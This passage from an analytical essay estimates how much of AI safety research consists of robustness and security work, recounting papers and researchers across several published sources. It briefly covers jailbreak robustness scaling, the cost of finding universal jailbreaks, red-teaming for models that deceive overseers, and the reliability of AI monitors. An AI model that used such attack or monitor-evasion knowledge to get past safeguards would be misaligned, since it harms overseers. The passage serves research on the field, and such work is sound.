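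*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. Its explanation is that a model can follow an instruction to resist an attack only if it can still make sense of the attacked input, which is easier when the input resembles its training data. Less robust models also benefited when the attack was weakened so that the inputs looked more familiar. On this account, a developer who skipped adversarial training would get less from longer reasoning.

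All these experiments used models well behind the leading ones of 2026. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, described earlier, used newer models. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least 240 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5, although both were advanced models available in the same month. General capability is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the effort each company put into defence probably explains much of it. Capability probably contributed indirectly, since developers use language models to write the training examples for their filters, but attackers can use language models too.

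### Which kinds keep up

Accuracy on difficult natural inputs correlates almost perfectly with capability. A paper that improves a classifier's score on unusual photographs may be excellent work, but a larger model would probably have improved the score too. Resistance to a fixed list of old attacks also tends to improve, because newer models understand language better or because developers train against the list.

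Resistance to an attacker who adapts lags behind capability, according to evidence from Go, jailbreaks and altered photographs, although longer reasoning is a partial exception. Calibration mostly lags too, at least when researchers measure it separately from accuracy. Neither the correlations nor the Go games settle whether out-of-distribution detection improves with capability. A more capable model may well be better at spotting a blurred scan or an unknown animal, but recognising that its own goal no longer fits the situation is a different task, and skill at pursuing the wrong goal doesn't help with it.

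A high correlation with capability doesn't show how safe models are. Suppose five models fail on 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of unfamiliar inputs, in exact order of capability. The correlation is 100%, yet the best model still fails one time in ten, which would be far too often for a model that monitors other AI systems. A high correlation alone therefore shouldn't exclude a topic from AI safety. Ren and colleagues come close to such a rule when they suggest that researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist as models grow, though this is sensible advice about what to work on next.

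Even if reliability improves with capability, it may come too late. If ordinary progress would make a monitor reliable in 2032, but companies start to depend on it in 2029, research that brings reliability forward by three years could prevent a disaster. People may also give more capable models more dangerous jobs while they wait for a property such as reliability to improve. In the same study, knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks rose steeply with capability, so each safeguard failure could do more harm.

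A low correlation with capability doesn't make a topic AI safety either. Several tests of social bias had low correlations, but few people would count work on them as protection against mass death. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Their method is most useful for estimating how much of an improvement would have happened anyway. Someone who discounts robustness papers could discount a new score on odd photographs more than a defence that survives an adaptive attacker, but would still have to ask what each failure could lead to.

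## How much the choice changes counts of papers and people

The best-known counts of AI safety research are based on papers' topics or citations and people's employers, not on what each failure studied could lead to. Most were published with enough detail to recalculate them without robustness and security research. Leaving this work out removes two fifths of the papers in one study, but only about one in thirty people from the best-known headcount. The difference comes mostly from which papers or people each list included in the first place.

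### Two fifths of the papers

Toner and Acharya counted 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback instead of following a written goal. They compared this count with the 1.9 million papers in all research clusters that were mostly about AI, and concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

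| Topic | Papers in its clusters | Papers likely to be on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | about 5,640 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | about 2,550 to 2,900 |
| Total | 15,197 | about 12,400 to 12,700 |

The 15,197 papers are 0.80% of the 1.9 million. Without the robustness clusters, 9,043 papers remain, or 0.48%. Most of the difference comes from a single cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. That cluster is bigger than the three reward-learning clusters combined, and removing it alone leaves 0.57%.

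The last column adjusts for papers that were placed in a cluster but were about something else. Toner and Acharya read random samples to estimate the relevant share of each cluster to within about ten percentage points. The share was 96% for the big adversarial cluster and lower for every other cluster, so robustness makes up 44% to 46% of the relevant papers. This is a range because the main text and the appendix give different shares for two of the reward-learning clusters (81% and 56% for one of them). Based on these figures, leaving out robustness lowers safety's share of AI papers from about 0.66% to about 0.36%.

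Grouping papers by citation probably favours robustness. People who write about adversarial examples cite the same few founding papers, so their work forms a tight group that is easy to find. All three robustness clusters on the shortlist passed the relevance test. Five of the seven interpretability clusters failed it, some because they mixed interpretability with subjects such as data visualisation or robot movement. Those five held only about 530 relevant papers, but many more may be scattered through clusters that never reached the shortlist.

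Even without robustness, this still isn't a count of work on catastrophic risk. The remaining 9,043 papers include nearly 1,500 in a cluster about extracting decision rules from neural networks and over 2,000 in one mostly about robots that learn by watching people. Toner and Acharya themselves thought reward learning fit the idea of AI safety less well than robustness did, because much of it seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to their users. A count that excluded robustness as too remote from catastrophe but included the robot papers would be hard to defend.

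They also found a ninth cluster, which someone using a narrow definition of AI safety would probably check first. It contained 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They left it out of the total because fewer than half its papers were about AI as such. About 41% of the cluster looked relevant, or roughly 520 papers, less than a tenth of the number on robustness.

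### What happens to the country rankings

American researchers led in robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Toner and Acharya found that robustness research grew rapidly in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was far behind. The European Union was also second in reward learning, and China was third. Leaving robustness out of the count therefore removes the topic in which Chinese researchers were most active.

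A hypothetical split of real totals shows how large the effect could be. ETO attributes 30% of its 45,000 articles (13,500) to authors at American organisations and 12% (5,400) to authors at Chinese ones, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Suppose 4,500 of the American articles and 3,000 of the Chinese ones are about robustness. Excluding them leaves 9,000 and 2,400, which raises the ratio to 3.75 to 1. This change in definition alone could lead someone to report that China neglects AI safety. The effect is probably larger in newer data, because American output on adversarial machine learning has since fallen slightly while Chinese output has doubled.

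Country shares can also change for reasons unrelated to the countries' research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and put the American share at 40%. A year later, the share for 2018 to 2023 was 30%, though the two periods have five of their six years in common. At face value, replacing 2017 with 2023 added 15,000 articles, of which only 1,500 were American. The American share of new work is unlikely to have dropped so far in one year, so part of the fall probably comes from changes in the data or in how ETO assigned articles to countries. Comparisons of countries with and without robustness should therefore use figures from the same release.

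### Conference papers since 2019

A more recent classification, from 2026, covers papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Its 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which hasn't met yet.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
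| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 298 are on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming and 199 on safeguards, for a total of 783, or 34%. Excluding all three groups leaves 1,545 papers and lowers safety's share of all accepted papers from 4.2% to 2.8%. Excluding only adversarial robustness lowers it to 3.6%. Excluding all three may remove too much even for someone who doesn't count robustness as safety, since red-teaming can include tests of whether a model deceives its overseers.

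The figures for the early years look far too low for anyone who counts robustness as safety, because the language model evidently put most papers on adversarial examples in other categories. Carlini's (2018) reading guide, last updated in November 2019, already pointed to a list of more than 1,000 such papers. Not all of them appeared at the three conferences, but many did. The classification prompt is public, so someone could add a line defining work on adversarial examples as safety and reclassify the whole set.

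Suppose that another 2% of accepted papers each year (a guess) were about robustness and the model classified them outside safety. Counting them as safety would add about 320 papers to the 114 from the first four years. It would also change the growth rate, which is the figure people are most likely to repeat. Safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, from 0.3% to 8.3%. With the extra 2%, it would have risen about 4.4-fold, from 2.3% to 10.3%. Much of the apparent growth in safety research could therefore reflect a shift from robustness, which the classification mostly leaves out, to kinds of work that it includes.

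The classification also covers only accepted papers, so it misses workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It scores each safety paper on how centrally it deals with safety, but not on its relevance to existential risk. The people who built it found that language models judge this relevance poorly and that human judgements of it can contradict each other. Programs can now easily sort papers by topic, but they cannot yet weight them by relevance to existential risk, as a funder concerned with catastrophe would want.

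### Who writes the papers

The same classification can be used to test counting by membership. After sorting the papers, its compilers searched for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the about 2,300 safety papers whose text they could retrieve, roughly 600 had such a link, including 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026.

A rule that counts only work tied to known safety groups would discard 84% of the 2026 safety papers, far more than removing robustness, red-teaming and safeguards would. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links between papers and these groups. Correcting for that raises the number of linked papers from 150 to about 167, which changes little. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that headcounts cover.

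The counts also depend on how a paper with several authors is credited. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. A total for "work by AI companies" could more than double depending on which method is used, even if the definition of safety stays the same.

Compilers of narrow lists often find papers by asking safety organisations what they have produced and by following the references in review articles. The compiler of one such bibliography later had doubts about including papers by Hendrycks, a leading robustness researcher, because he thought they would have existed even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. That test is stricter than asking whether the author was worried. It excludes good work that somebody else would have done anyway, which is seldom clear from a title or abstract.

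### Forty-five thousand articles

ETO's total of 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 is the largest of the published counts and the hardest to break down. ETO says these articles make up about 2% of AI research, which implies about 2.25 million AI articles over the same period. ETO has since extended its data to 2024, but the total stops at 2023 and so leaves out much of the recent work on jailbreaks.

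ETO warns that its classifier sometimes labels an article as safety when it isn't. The classifier must also miss some that are. The two errors push in opposite directions:

true number = labelled number × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the fraction of articles labelled as safety that are actually about safety, and recall is the fraction of all safety articles that the classifier finds. With a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, the true number of safety articles would be 37,500. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, it would be 67,500. Both pairs of rates are hypothetical, but neither would be surprising for a concept this vague. The difference between the two totals is larger than any plausible effect of leaving robustness out.

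The total of 45,000 articles isn't broken down by topic, so the robustness share has to be estimated from other sources. The 40% in Toner and Acharya is probably too high, since they searched for only three topics and ETO also counts work on bias and alignment. ETO's earlier release named five themes among the prominent clusters of safety research. Two of them, data poisoning and out-of-distribution detection, concern robustness or security, and the others were explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. If robustness and security make up 20% to 40% of the total, they account for 9,000 to 18,000 articles. Excluding them leaves 27,000 to 36,000 and lowers safety's share of AI research from 2% to between 1.2% and 1.6%.

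### The longest list of adversarial papers

Carlini kept adding to his list for years. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, and a group at the university now continues it automatically. The group trained a simple program on the original list. The program scores each new preprint by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and keeps those that score at least 40%. Between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026 it kept 2,806 preprints, or about eight a day.

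In tests, a paper from the original list outscored one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But there are far more papers on other subjects, so even rare mistakes add up. If the program read 200,000 papers and wrongly included one in 200, it would add 1,000 false entries. Only about 40 of the 226 papers that Waseda University lists for August 2026 scored 90% or more, and over half scored below 70%.

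The titles vary widely. One August paper is about clothing designed to hide its wearer from software that detects people. Others are about jailbreaks, malware, and robots that follow instructions on paper held in front of their cameras. A paper on using machine learning to protect websites from a common attack scored 73%, but ETO would leave it out because it uses AI to defend something other than AI. A paper on recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil scored 71%, though its title doesn't mention an attack.

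Subtracting the 13,697 entries on Carlini's list from ETO's 45,000 would not give a reliable count of safety papers without adversarial examples. Carlini's list runs to September 2025, while ETO's total stops at the end of 2023. His list covers arXiv preprints, whereas ETO's collection also draws on several databases of published work. Carlini called his list unfiltered, so it includes papers that ETO's rules would exclude, and ETO's classifier will have missed some that its rules would include. Subtraction would also leave in all the robustness research that has nothing to do with attackers.

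The list does give a rough upper limit for adversarial examples. By about 2024, the literature on them had reached some 9,000 papers. They are unlikely to make up much more than 20% of ETO's total of 45,000, even if it includes them all. For robustness and security research as a whole to reach 40%, the total would also have to include about as many papers on unfamiliar inputs, testing and other kinds of security.

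### Counting people

The 2025 headcount lists 620 full-time equivalents at active technical organisations. It labels five of these organisations as AI security (Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research), and they have 21 people between them. Removing them lowers the total by 3%, to 599. Ordinary errors in the list are as large as that. For example, Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so deleting the duplicate would lower the total by at least 10.

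Other robustness researchers are probably in the miscellaneous category, whose active organisations have about 210 people, including those at FAR.AI and Google DeepMind. If a third of these people work on robustness, removing that third and the security firms lowers the total from 620 to 529, or by 15%. Removing the whole category and the security firms leaves 389, but that would also exclude people who work almost entirely on loss of control.

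Critics of the headcount were more concerned about the people it had missed. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it leaves out many academics who do safety work under another name, and he thought it also lacked many Chinese groups. It listed 10 people at his own centre, where he would have said 18. The compiler agreed with the main point. He had found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites.

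Counts of safety staff at the leading AI companies also vary by source. The headcount lists 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. In its third annual review of the field, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training. Counting those people would change the total far more than dropping every security firm on the list.

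Arb Research's review includes some security work, such as filters against jailbreaks and defences against poisoned training data, although it states "We don't cover security or resilience at all". It does leave out secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. Its figures are more than 100 people for safeguards such as jailbreak filters, more than 100 for red-teaming, and 5 to 20 for poisoning. Anyone who took the statement literally and added a separate estimate for security would count many of these people twice.

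### Turning papers into people

No published headcount covers university researchers who work on robustness under another name, so the only way to include them is to start from their papers:

full-time equivalents = papers per year × person-years per paper

Suppose researchers publish 2,000 robustness and security papers a year, and each paper takes half a person-year, for example because four authors each spend an eighth of the year on it. That work adds up to 1,000 full-time equivalents. Both numbers are uncertain, so the table includes different values for each.

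| Papers per year | A quarter of a person-year each | Half | A whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Waseda University's list grows by about 2,900 papers a year, close to the figure in the bottom row. The list includes false entries and papers on unrelated kinds of attack, but it misses work on unfamiliar inputs and papers never posted as preprints. I would start from the middle row, though I'm not very confident in it.

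The time per paper is even less certain. Dividing the 620 people in the headcount by the 150 conference papers linked to safety groups in 2026 overstates it by some large, unknown factor, because staff at safety organisations also write preprints and blog posts, test models and train newcomers, and the 150 papers come from only two conferences. The result is about four person-years per paper, and at that rate 2,000 robustness papers would need over 8,000 people.

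Adding the central estimate of 1,000 robustness researchers missed by the headcount more than doubles it, from 620 to 1,620. Across the estimates in the table, the total ranges from 870 to 3,620. Some of these people may already be among the 620, since FAR.AI and others publish on adversarial attacks, but the overlap is small compared with the other uncertainties. Removing the robustness researchers already in the 620 barely changes the headcount.

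At the 80% discount that Leech chose, the 1,000 academics count as 200. At 97%, roughly what Shlegeris's guess implied for the larger of the two academic groups considered earlier, they count as 30. The conversion rate matters little at the steeper discount, because even the largest figure in the table, 3,000, would count as only 90.

### The estimates side by side

The next table applies the main counting rules to all four sources. It assumes that robustness and security make up 20% to 40% of ETO's articles, and that 1,000 academics are missing from the headcount. The threat-model row counts one in ten general robustness papers, half of the papers on red-teaming and safeguards, all 21 people at the security firms, and one in ten of the missing academics. These fractions are guesses, chosen because few image defences but many tests of chatbot safeguards have a plausible link to catastrophe.

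| Rule for robustness and security | Toner and Acharya, 2022 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | ETO, 2018–2023 | People, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 15,197 (0.80% of AI papers) | 2,328 (4.2%) | 45,000 (2%) | 1,620 |
| Count it at an 80% discount | 10,300 (0.54%) | 1,700 (3.0%) | 30,600–37,800 (1.4–1.7%) | 800 |
| Count by threat model | 9,700 (0.51%) | 1,800 (3.3%) | 28,800–36,900 (1.3–1.6%) | 720 |
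| Leave it out | 9,043 (0.48%) | 1,545 (2.8%) | 27,000–36,000 (1.2–1.6%) | 599 |
| Count it separately | 9,043 and 6,154 | 1,545 and 783 | 27,000–36,000 and 9,000–18,000 | 599 and 1,021 |
| Count only known safety groups, whatever the topic | Not available | About 600 (1.1%) | Not available | 620 |

Counting only known safety groups cuts the number of conference papers to about a quarter. The other rules change the paper counts by a factor of at most about 1.7. Differences between the sources are larger. Safety is 0.8% of AI papers in the first column and 4.2% in the second, mainly because the sources cover different years, kinds of publication and lists of topics. Comparing the lowest share in the first column with the highest in the second can make the field look more than eight times bigger or smaller, but only part of that gap comes from counting robustness.

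The way robustness research is classified affects the count of people more than the count of papers, and the highest total for people is 2.7 times the lowest. Almost all of that gap comes from an assumption about academics whom nobody has counted. A survey asking a few hundred researchers how much of their year each of their recent robustness papers took would narrow the range more than further debate about definitions. It could also ask what they hoped to prevent, so that the narrow rule could be applied with some evidence about motives.

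### How to report a count

Published estimates should list robustness and security on separate lines from other work and give totals with and without them. They should also separate work on image classifiers, work on jailbreaks and safeguards, and the protection of weights and training data. Readers who care about catastrophe will want to weight these three very differently, which they can't do if the estimate combines them in a single line for "adversarial robustness".

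A written rule needs examples of hard cases. "AI safety, excluding security" could include or exclude a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and readers would need a list of borderline papers with the compiler's decisions to know which. Compilers who use a language model can publish its reasons for each paper, as the conference classification's compilers did. They should also have people check a random sample of both the papers the model accepted and those it rejected, since the missing adversarial papers from before 2023 would have shown up among the rejected ones.

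Growth rates need the same treatment as the total. Robustness research began growing quickly around 2017 and work on chatbots around 2023, so when the field seems to have begun depends on which of them is counted. When an estimate converts papers into people, the same sentence should give the result, the number of papers, the time per paper and any discount, so that readers can replace any figure they doubt.

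For 2025, such a statement might report that about 600 full-time equivalents worked at organisations known for technical AI safety, not counting AI security firms. Another 500 to 2,000 probably worked on robustness and security elsewhere, assuming 2,000 papers a year and three months to a year of work on each. A funder who believes that a tenth of the second group's work is relevant to catastrophic risk can add 50 to 200 to the first figure.
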